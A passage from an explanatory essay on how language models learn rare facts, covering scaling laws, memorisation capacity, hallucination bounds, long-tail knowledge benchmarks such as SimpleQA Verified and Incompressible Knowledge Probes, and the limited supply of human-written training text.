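The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) that scaling laws are mainly a property of datasets, provided the model is flexible enough, though he marked the idea as "pretty uncertain". In 2026 he developed it into an account of training in which a model first learns correlations that occur everywhere and then increasingly rare and complicated ones. He compares the model to a telescope, which picks up fainter detail with a wider aperture (more parameters) or a longer exposure (more data).

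Millidge also tries to explain why there is always more detail to find. Categories divide into subcategories, which divide again. If each division produces ten times as many features, each a tenth as common, then every level accounts for about the same share of the data. This corresponds to *a* close to zero, which fits the small exponents researchers measure. If the shares shrank quickly from level to level, a small model would soon learn nearly everything useful. If they grew, no model of practical size could distinguish most of the data from noise.

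Developers can make a rare feature easier to learn by making it more common in the training data. Suppose advanced mathematics ranks around 1,000,000th among the features of ordinary web text. If developers filter the text and add synthetic mathematics until it ranks around 100,000th, Millidge estimates that a model needs roughly a tenth of the resources to learn it. The derivation above similarly gives a tenth of the parameters, or about a twelfth of the data if *a* is 0.083. This works for a skill that developers know they want, but is much less useful for the billions of individual facts in the tail, because raising some of them in rank pushes others down.

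Millidge's "features" include both facts and rules, so a law of physics can rank high even if each event it covers is rare.

### How many facts fit in a model

The derivation assumes that each fact uses up a fixed amount of a model's capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured that amount in *Physics of Language Models* by training language models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so a model could not infer them from anything else. They also presented the same facts in many forms by varying the wording and order of the sentences.

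The attributes in each biography were chosen at random, so the information they contain is easy to calculate. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date takes about 16 bits, and the five attributes together take about 47. Allen-Zhu and Li used how accurately a trained model predicted the attributes to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. The 2-bit figure barely changed with the size or shape of the network, or with the kind of biography. With some further training, the models could answer questions about the facts, so they had learned more than strings of words. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language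 textbooks combined.

We can use these figures to estimate what a very large model could hold. A model with a trillion parameters, at 1 bit each, stores a trillion bits. If a fact takes 50 bits, slightly more than the five attributes above, that is room for 20 billion facts. Giving each fact 100 exposures of 30 tokens takes

$$20\ \text{billion} \times 100 \times 30 = 60\ \text{trillion tokens}$$

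and all of that text would have to consist of statements of these facts. Raising the number of exposures to 1,000 doubles the storage to 40 billion facts but requires 1,200 trillion tokens. Shorter facts don't help with the data either. The model has room for about 62 billion birth dates of 16 bits each, but showing it each of them 100 times would take nearly 190 trillion tokens. For facts in the long tail, then, exposures are likely to run out before parameters do, because the supply of text is limited.

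Training on text without useful facts further increases the data and model size needed to store a rare fact. When seven out of every eight training tokens were "junk", capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000. Putting a special token before the useful text, similar to labeling a web page with its site's name, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold loss. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can learn on its own which sources are rich in knowledge.

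Other estimates are of the same order. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Morris and colleagues' capacity estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. None of these figures measures how much a model retains of a fact it has seen only two or three times. Each biography also appeared equally often within an experiment, whereas in real text a rare fact competes with common ones for the model's capacity.

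### Why accuracy can depend on memorising single examples

Feldman (2019) proves in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a classifier trained on long-tailed data may have to memorise single examples to come close to the best possible accuracy, even though any such example could be an error or a one-off.

In a set of labelled bird photographs, some combinations of species, angle and background may be so rare that each appears in only one photograph. That photograph could belong to a group that makes up about 1/*n* of all pictures, where *n* is the size of the training set, in which case more like it will probably turn up. It could also belong to a group so rare that nothing like it will ever turn up again. A learner can't tell which from one example, so it has to memorise both kinds to avoid losing accuracy on the first.

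Feldman's theorem gives the cost as

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{number of single examples not fitted}$$

where the last term is an average over possible training sets. The factor τ₁, which is unrelated to the threshold τ above, is the average true frequency of an item that has appeared exactly once. With 50,000 kinds of item whose frequencies follow Zipf's law and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one of their kind. In a task with ten classes, a learner that fails to fit them makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible learner, whose error is about 15 percent.

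Feldman counts a label as memorised if the learner gets it right with the example in the training set but probably wouldn't without it. By this definition, memorising matters only when the other examples don't reveal the label. If a mislabelled picture belongs to a common group, the learner should rely on the other pictures in the group.

Methods that protect privacy provide some evidence for the theory, because they limit how much a model can learn from any one example. Feldman cites a privacy-preserving method that reached 82.7 percent accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8 percent for the same model without it. The method adds noise to training, so the gap may not come entirely from lost memorisation. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* reports that later experiments on images and language also supported the theory.

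The theorem concerns what an ideal learner should do with a single example. It doesn't show that a language model can store a fact after one exposure, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that doing so reliably is hard. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

### Facts seen once and false statements

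Facts that appear only once also indicate how much a dataset leaves out. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next example will contain a new fact as the share of existing examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 1,000 posts each report what somebody had for lunch, and 400 of them contain a fact found in no other post, the next post has an estimated 40 percent chance of containing a new fact.

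This follows from Hutter's formula. Item *k* appears exactly once in *n* examples with probability *n* × *p*ₖ × (1 − *p*ₖ) to the power *n* − 1. Adding this up over all items and dividing by *n* gives exactly Hutter's expected error after *n* − 1 examples. We can therefore estimate how much remains unseen by counting the items that appear exactly once and dividing by *n*, without knowing any of the true frequencies.

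More data lowers this share, but there are always facts seen only once, because new rare facts keep appearing as older ones get a second mention. With *a* = 0.5, about two thirds of the distinct items in a large collection appear only once, however much the collection grows.

Kalai and Vempala use the estimate to show that a language model that predicts well, in the sense of being calibrated, will make false statements. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she gives a 30 percent chance. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability occur about that often in real text.

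Real text keeps stating facts that were not in the training data, so a calibrated model has to give some probability to statements it has never seen. With arbitrary facts, it can't tell which unseen statements are true. For every true account of somebody's lunch, there are vastly many plausible false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. In the simplest form of the bound, with at least 99 percent probability over possible training sets,

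$$\text{false statements} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose a model is trained on a million documents, half of which contain a fact found nowhere else, and its miscalibration is 0.05. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007, so the model must produce false statements at least 44 percent of the time when it generates facts of this kind. The result doesn't depend on the network's design, and it assumes error-free training data.

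The bound is much less informative about facts that appear several times. Titles of academic papers usually appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause of invented titles. In their theory, as in Hutter's, a single repetition can be enough for a learner to get a fact right. But Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only half as much per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact as after 1,000. A real network can therefore get wrong many facts that an ideal learner would know.

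*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in experiments that the exact strength of the relation among false statements, facts seen once and miscalibration varied a great deal between models and datasets. Its conclusions therefore concern only the general pattern, and the bound does not predict a particular model's error rate.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 paper with the birthday test, Kalai and colleagues explain that a model can avoid these false statements by answering when it has the fact and otherwise saying "I don't know". A system that did this perfectly would make no false statements, however many facts appeared only once in its training data. This doesn't contradict the bound, because such a system is badly calibrated in the sense above. People seldom write that they don't know something, so a model that often says so no longer matches real text.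 OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce, showed that post-training made GPT-4 less calibrated on a multiple-choice exam.

Saying "I don't know" also requires the model to recognise which facts it lacks. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers could detect many false statements from a model's internal activity or its probabilities, so the model contains at least some of the information it needs to do this. But a model that abstains still can't provide the birthday someone asked for.

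### Why regularities can escape these limits

These results all assume that learning some items doesn't help with learning another. Hutter's table cannot generalise, Allen-Zhu and Li chose their attributes at random, and Feldman's result concerns labels that the rest of the data doesn't reveal. Kalai and Vempala assume that every unseen statement is, on average, equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but false for regularities.

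The artificial task of Michaud and colleagues shows the difference. There are about 10³⁰ possible strings of 100 bits, and the largest fixed training set had 5 million examples, so almost none of the test strings could have appeared in training. Once the network had learned the rule for a subtask, it still answered correctly on new strings. The number of exposures mattered, since the network learned rare subtasks later, but it needed exposure to the rule, not to each string.

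*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a similar result for data generated by layers of rules, somewhat like a grammar. Each symbol expands into a group of lower-level symbols, each of which expands again. When the rules are equally common, a network learns all of them once the number of training examples passes about *v* × *m*ᴸ, where *v* is the number of symbols, *m* is the number of ways to expand each one, and *L* is the number of layers. With 8 symbols, 8 ways to expand each one into a pair, and 3 layers, that is about 4,100 examples. The same rules can generate nearly 17 million different strings, and a lookup table would need all of them in its training data.

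Many scientific facts fall between birthdays and arithmetic, because existing data makes them plausible but doesn't settle whether they are true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) extends Kalai and Vempala's theory to this case. The paper separates unseen statements that the data makes plausible from the rest, whose truth remains a matter of chance. If half of the plausible candidates are true, a model that proposes them will make, on average, one discovery for every false statement.

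Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training language models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and to propose changes to DNA sequences. The correct answers came from data published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once led to more correct proposals, even though the theory links such facts to false statements. They report that differences in training-set diversity could not explain the effect. In a field with regularities, a rare example can thus help a model guess what else might be true, in addition to teaching it a single fact.

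A model still needs data to learn a regularity, and a rule that applies only to rare events can itself be rare in the training data. A model may also be slow to find a rule that the data supports. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that models in Morris and colleagues' experiments memorised examples until their capacity was full and only then began to generalise. If larger models do the same, adding parameters without adding data could make them learn the rule later.

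## How well do language models know rare facts, and does a larger model still help?

In theory, whether a model learns a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training data and how many facts the model can store. Testing this on real models requires counting how often particular facts appear in hundreds of gigabytes of text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) were among the first to do so, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*.

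### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal and colleagues used short trivia questions, such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They ran entity-linking software, which matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. For this question, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence, which they called the relevant documents.

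The number of relevant documents is only a rough measure of exposure to a fact. The researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions and found that 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27 percent contained useful information but not the full answer. A question with ten relevant documents may therefore have only three or four that are enough to answer it.

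Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000. Larger models were also more accurate, even on common facts. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

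People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is the opposite of the models' pattern. This suggests that the models' trouble with rare facts isn't simply due to harder questions.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the documents caused the difference. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web dataset, then chose 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30 percent of the dataset. A second model, trained on the remaining text, did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions with few, where both models did poorly. The second model also had 30 percent fewer training steps, which probably accounts for a small part of the gap.

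The best-known result is an extrapolation. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in almost a straight line with the logarithm of its size (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM has. The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, 10¹⁵, for "competitive" accuracy. Both sizes are far beyond what developers could build.

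Kandpal and colleagues did not expect more data to help much either. Enlarging a dataset fivefold usually gave only small gains. Independently collected datasets also covered the same facts with similar relative frequency, so facts that were rare in one would still be rare if the datasets were combined.

### Popularity, and the same pattern in images

At about the same time, Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy also rose with a subject's popularity on PopQA, a set of some 14,000 questions. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which are much easier to obtain than document counts. Larger models mainly got better at popular facts and hardly improved on the least popular ones. Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, call scaling "highly beneficial" to long-tail accuracy. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since accuracy does rise steadily with size, but each further gain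 requires a model ten times larger.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in models that learn from images and their captions. They counted how often concepts appeared in five training datasets and compared the counts with how well 34 models performed on those concepts. Performance rose linearly as the number of examples rose exponentially. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a bird species adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points require a total of 10,000 examples, and the ten after that require 100,000.

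The "Let It Wag!" test, named after the long tail, collects rare concepts, and all the models tested did poorly on it. Some of the difficulty is probably that the facts are arbitrary. A species' name reveals little about what the animal looks like, so a model has to see the two together to learn which name goes with which animal.

### Grading facts by obscurity

Developers of the leading models no longer publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how many training documents are relevant to a fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 preprint by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, instead uses other models to measure how obscure a fact is. Its 1,400 questions ask for things like the year a museum opened, or a computer scientist's subfield and one of their papers. Li sorted them into seven tiers of 200 using six reference models of increasing capability. A question belongs to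 a tier if that tier's reference model answers it correctly and the model one tier below does not.

| Tier | Reference model | Points of accuracy gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
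| 7 | none | 2.2 |

The last column comes from 93 open models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A tenfold increase in size adds more than 20 points in tiers 3 to 5. Size makes little difference in tier 1, because nearly every model knows those facts, or in tiers 6 and 7, because almost no open model knows the facts there.

Averaged over all seven tiers, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). The preprint's slope and size estimates imply roughly

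$$\text{accuracy in percent} \approx 24 + 15.9 \times \log_{10}(\text{parameters in billions})$$

so a model with 10 billion parameters should score about 40 percent, one with 100 billion about 56 percent, and one with a trillion about 72 percent. Li also uses the line in reverse to estimate the size of closed models. GPT-5.5, which scored 82.6 percent, comes out at about 4.7 trillion parameters.

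These estimates are coarse. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, half of the predictions were wrong by a factor of 1.48 or more, and the 90 percent range extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. For GPT-5.5, the range is 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. Li estimates that Grok 4 has 2 trillion parameters, with a range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. Elon Musk has claimed that it has 3 trillion, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models.

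Li's method counts refusals as misses, so it underestimates the size of cautious models. Its estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 890 billion parameters for version 4.5 to about 240 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. The fit between size and score is also close partly because he used models of different sizes to define the tiers and dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. But size also predicted scores well (R² = 0.90) on SimpleQA, which OpenAI built differently, although Li could compare only ten open models with published scores.

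His most useful result on whether size still matters comes from comparing 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given size, newer models did not know significantly more of the facts than older ones. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, and the uncertainty range included zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that rewards reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Improved methods have thus made small models much better at reasoning, but apparently not at storing facts.

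Many large models now use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some of the parameters for each token. The total number of parameters predicted these models' factual knowledge better than the number of active parameters (R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41). This suggests that inactive parameters still hold facts.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also supports the idea that each fact needs its own exposures. For well-known places and institutions, models gave the right name 73 percent of the time and the right founding or opening year 47 percent of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 percent. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. Models did about 20 points better on the founding years of academic journals than the journals' prominence would suggest. Li attributes this to bibliographies, which repeat the information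 whenever they cite an article.

### Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions

A closed-book test measures what a model can answer without a search engine or other tools. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built one, *SimpleQA Verified*, by cleaning up OpenAI's SimpleQA. The original had 4,326 questions, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and some of its answers were wrong. They removed near-duplicates, checked sources and kept 1,000 questions. One question is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 basketball season, and the answer is 25.

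With tools, models got nearly perfect scores. Without tools, in September 2025, the results looked like this:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.2% | 73.8% | 16.0% |

Claude Opus 4 answered about as many questions correctly as GPT-5 mini, but it was right on 54 percent of the questions it attempted, the same as GPT-5. That percentage probably overstates its knowledge, since a model that declines most questions can answer only the ones it is surest of. Because Claude Opus 4 declined so many, the score does not show how much it had stored.

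*SimpleQA Verified*, as run by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how much caution can distort a comparison of models' knowledge. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2 percent. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent. Epoch AI retired all the earlier scores. The new ones are better for comparing stored knowledge, but they include more lucky guesses and no longer show whether a model recognises what it doesn't know.

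Closed-book scores have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1 percent correct on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also reported 35 percent fewer errors on FACTS Parametric. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes this benchmark as 2,104 questions that reflect what users want to know, with answers that appear in Wikipedia. The designers selected questions that were difficult for a group of open models.

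Artificial Analysis runs another test, AA-Omniscience, with questions from business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. The best accuracy rose from 57 percent in April 2026, for GPT-5.5, to 67 percent by early September, for Claude Fable 5.1. In October, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, and Fable 5.1 still led with 68 percent. Scores on the public and private questions were almost identical on average, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the improvement.

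Besides accuracy, the test has a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46. If that is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 68 percent of the questions correctly and 22 percent wrongly, and gave partial answers or none to about 10 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and answered wrongly on only 11 percent of the questions it didn't get right. On the same assumption, it answered about 59 percent of all the questions correctly and 5 percent wrongly, and gave partial answers or none to 37 percent. Fable 5.1 therefore recalled more facts, but a user could trust Gemini 4 Carbon's answers more.

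These gains do not come from size alone. Developers also changed their data and post-training between versions, and Fable 5.1 got its score at its maximum reasoning setting, so that score partly reflects test-time computation.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A wrong answer on any of these tests could mean that the model never stored the fact or that it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes for 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

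To test storage, they gave the model the original passage, typically about 100 words, and cut it off just before the fact. The model had to finish the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on at least one of these tasks. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the fact in its original direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two in reverse, such as which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

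Larger models stored many more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had neither stored nor otherwise worked out fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95 to 98 percent. But when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts.

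This difference was largest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model needs to pass either of two tests to count as having stored a fact, but all four tests to count as knowing it. If it passed each test independently 90 percent of the time, it would appear to store 99 percent of facts but know only 66 percent. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect. Recall was also imperfect in each direction separately, with GPT-5 recalling 83 percent of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse.

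The storage test may also overstate how many facts models have stored. The researchers removed facts that were easy to guess from the passage, but 100 words of context can still narrow down the possible answers. These caveats weaken the claim that models store nearly all the facts, but not the finding that they often miss a fact in one setting that they can produce in another.

Calderon and colleagues found that performance depended on the question's direction and whether the original context was present. Rephrasing the question in more natural language had no significant effect. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from four answers, so it had probably learned the link between the two things in both directions.

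When reasoning-trained models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but failed to recall directly, and at most about a fifth of the facts they hadn't stored. Recalling these facts took no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think the extra text mainly helps a model retrieve what it already has. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found a much smaller benefit, an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, and none in the most obscure tier. Its average covers all the questions, including those about facts the model never stored, and some models refused more often when they reasoned.

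### How rare facts get lost

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, review research on why rare knowledge is fragile. They distinguish four ways knowledge can be rare. It may be in a language or dialect with little text online, belong to a culture that the web covers poorly, come from a specialist field, or concern a period with little data, such as the months after training or a seldom-discussed part of history.

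They also divide the causes of loss into four stages, starting with pretraining. Rare facts change the weights only slightly, and later updates from more common material can overwrite those changes. A model can also lower its training loss with a safe guess. For text about someone in 18th-century France, for example, it can guess "peasant" without learning that person's actual occupation.

The second stage is how the model represents a fact internally. Tokenizers split unusual names into several pieces, which makes the names harder to learn. The interference Liu described between overlapping features is also worst for rare features.

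*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that popular facts can suppress less popular ones, and that false answers become more common as popularity increases. The preprint's results are consistent with this. After adjusting for citation counts, models recognised 23 percent of computer scientists with common East Asian names and 45 percent of those with distinctive names. Only 57 percent of the models recognised Eric Mitchell, an AI researcher credited with a widely used method, whose name is shared by a film director who dominates web searches. Shared names may also be harder because the model has to work out which pages are about the same person.

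Developers usually post-train models on a small set of examples that contains few obscure facts. Badhe and colleagues say this can teach a model to hedge or give generic answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites separate work by Chen and colleagues in which models forgot isolated facts over successive rounds of fine-tuning. Hedging and forgetting can produce the same low score, but changing the prompt may be enough to overcome hedging, as Epoch AI's test shows, while a forgotten fact may require new training.

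The last stage is decoding, when software picks the next token from the model's probabilities. Many systems discard the least likely tokens to keep the text coherent, and the correct name may be among them. Kandpal and colleagues' tests and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* both always used the most probable token, so discarding unlikely tokens can't explain the models' errors in either.

### Was the extrapolation wrong?

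Kandpal and colleagues' estimate that a model would need about 10¹⁵ parameters for good accuracy on rare facts now looks far too high. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3 percent of the stored facts, or about 60 percent of all the facts tested. With reasoning, it recalled nearly 80 percent of all the facts. Google does not disclose the model's size, but nobody has the hardware to train a model with 10¹⁵ parameters.

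The comparison isn't exact, because the original test counted a question as rare only if it had fewer than 100 relevant documents, and the subject of a rarely visited Wikipedia page may have hundreds elsewhere. Outsiders can't repeat that test on Gemini without its training data.

The straight line would also have been misleading because it described a single family of models, all trained on the same text. It left out any gains from larger or better datasets, post-training and reasoning.

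The relation may also curve over a wide enough range of model sizes. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, accuracy on facts of a given rarity follows an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of model size. It stays low for small models, rises steeply, and then levels off. A line fitted to the flat lower part will greatly overestimate the size needed.

On the sixth tier, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 16.5 percent without reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 67 percent. At the open models' rate of 7.7 points per tenfold increase in parameters, matching that score would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, about the same as Kandpal and colleagues' figure. The tier exaggerates the gap because it contains only questions that a large open model had failed and a leading closed model had answered. Even so, the example shows that extrapolating a slope measured on models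 that mostly fail can produce an absurd forecast.

The more basic finding from 2023, that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size, has held up much better. Li's results suggest that a larger model still helps, with ten times the parameters adding about 16 points when averaged over his tiers. They also suggest that small models aren't catching up on facts as they are on reasoning.

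Calderon and colleagues expect future improvements to come less from scaling than from better use of what models already store. That is plausible for Wikipedia facts, since the strongest models have apparently stored nearly all of those in the test, but less convincing for more obscure facts. The best models correctly answer only 22 to 28 percent of the questions in Li's seventh tier, and some of those answers are lucky guesses. A computer scientist with more than 10,000 citations was known to an average of 59 percent of 140 models of all sizes, compared with 7 percent for one with fewer than 100 citations.

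## Is there enough data on rare things, and can the shortage be made up?

Collecting more text mostly adds more about things that are already common. In the earlier example of a million people whose mentions follow Zipf's law, making the collection ten times larger would add about 130 million mentions, more than half of them of the 1,000 most famous people. The collection would have to grow to a hundred times its original size for the least-mentioned person to reach 100 mentions, the level at which Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

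Real web crawls may do worse than this, because many of the extra pages repeat older ones. Lee Seong-yeop, who teaches intellectual property strategy at Korea University, discusses the problem in *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, a January 2026 article in the Korean newspaper 아시아경제. He argues that developers have already gone through most of the public web, and that further text is increasingly low-quality material that has been duplicated or reworked.

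Some facts appear only in a single letter or parish register that nobody has digitised, and others were never written down. If such a fact is arbitrary, no amount of computation on other documents will recover it.

Most of the remedies developers use for the shortage only expose a model more often to information already in its data. A remedy can also add information that the data lacks.

### How much human text is left?

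*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), from Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of the stock of public human-written text: about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes only text good enough for training, and it is adjusted upward because models can usefully train on the same text several times. That adjustment raised it by a factor of two to five, so the distinct text amounts to perhaps 60 to 150 trillion tokens.

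They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 80 percent confidence. The date depends on how developers divide computation between a larger model and more data. The stock would last until about 2028 if they used about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. But many developers train smaller models on more data because small models are cheaper to run. The stock would last until 2027 if they used five times that ratio, and would already have run out in 2025 if they used a hundred times.

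In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They revised this forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections of books and papers as training data, and that training repeatedly on the same text did little harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still cites the range of 2026 to 2032.

Training computation is growing faster than the supply of text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much training computation as those of 2025. If developers enlarged models and datasets by the same factor, each would grow about 32-fold. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. A dataset 32 times as large would have 480 trillion, well above the central estimate of the stock of text. Developers could instead enlarge only the model. Villalobos and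 colleagues calculate that this could be equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in computation before progress levels off.

The estimate leaves out private messages, images, video and paywalled archives. Some developers now buy access to such archives. Amazon, for example, signed a licensing agreement with the *New York Times* in May 2025, Stanford HAI reports. Buying an archive can add facts that the open web lacks, whereas crawling the same web again mostly repeats facts already collected. But much of what an archive contains also appears there only once.

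### Is pretraining still improving?

A shortage of data should eventually show up as slower progress in pretraining. OpenAI provided some evidence on this when it published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{average loss}}$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is the average loss. The last two columns below convert OpenAI's figures and add one from Microsoft.

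| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| Recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

Mowshowitz reports on thezvi that the loss fell sharply by GPT-6.2, after a long flat stretch up to GPT-5.2, and that an unreleased model has gone lower still. Pretraining has therefore not stalled. But OpenAI credits the improvement to research and computation, which do not add to the supply of human text. The result suggests that developers can still get more out of the data they have.

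Microsoft's figure is useful because another company ran the same test. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, says the numbers are directly comparable because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Most companies' figures are not comparable, because a tokenizer that cuts text into larger pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions. Suleyman therefore suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token.

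The size of the improvement is hard to judge because nobody knows how low the loss can go. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the loss that could be removed if the unpredictable part of OpenAI's test code accounts for a loss of 0.6, but only a quarter if it accounts for 0.3.

Average loss also doesn't show how well a model handles rare facts, and it can even fall while the model gets worse at them. Suppose 1 percent of tokens depend on rare facts and have a loss of 6, while the other 99 percent have a loss of 0.70. The average is 0.753. If the loss on the rare tokens rises to 8 and the loss on the common ones falls to 0.67, the average falls to 0.743. Researchers would need to report the loss separately for facts of different frequency to detect this.

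OpenAI's test data makes the problem worse because it is the company's own code, which contains few birthdays or founding dates. Following rules and keeping track of names help a model predict code, so a lower loss on it may reflect better learning of regularities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related criticism from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate.

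### Reading the same text again

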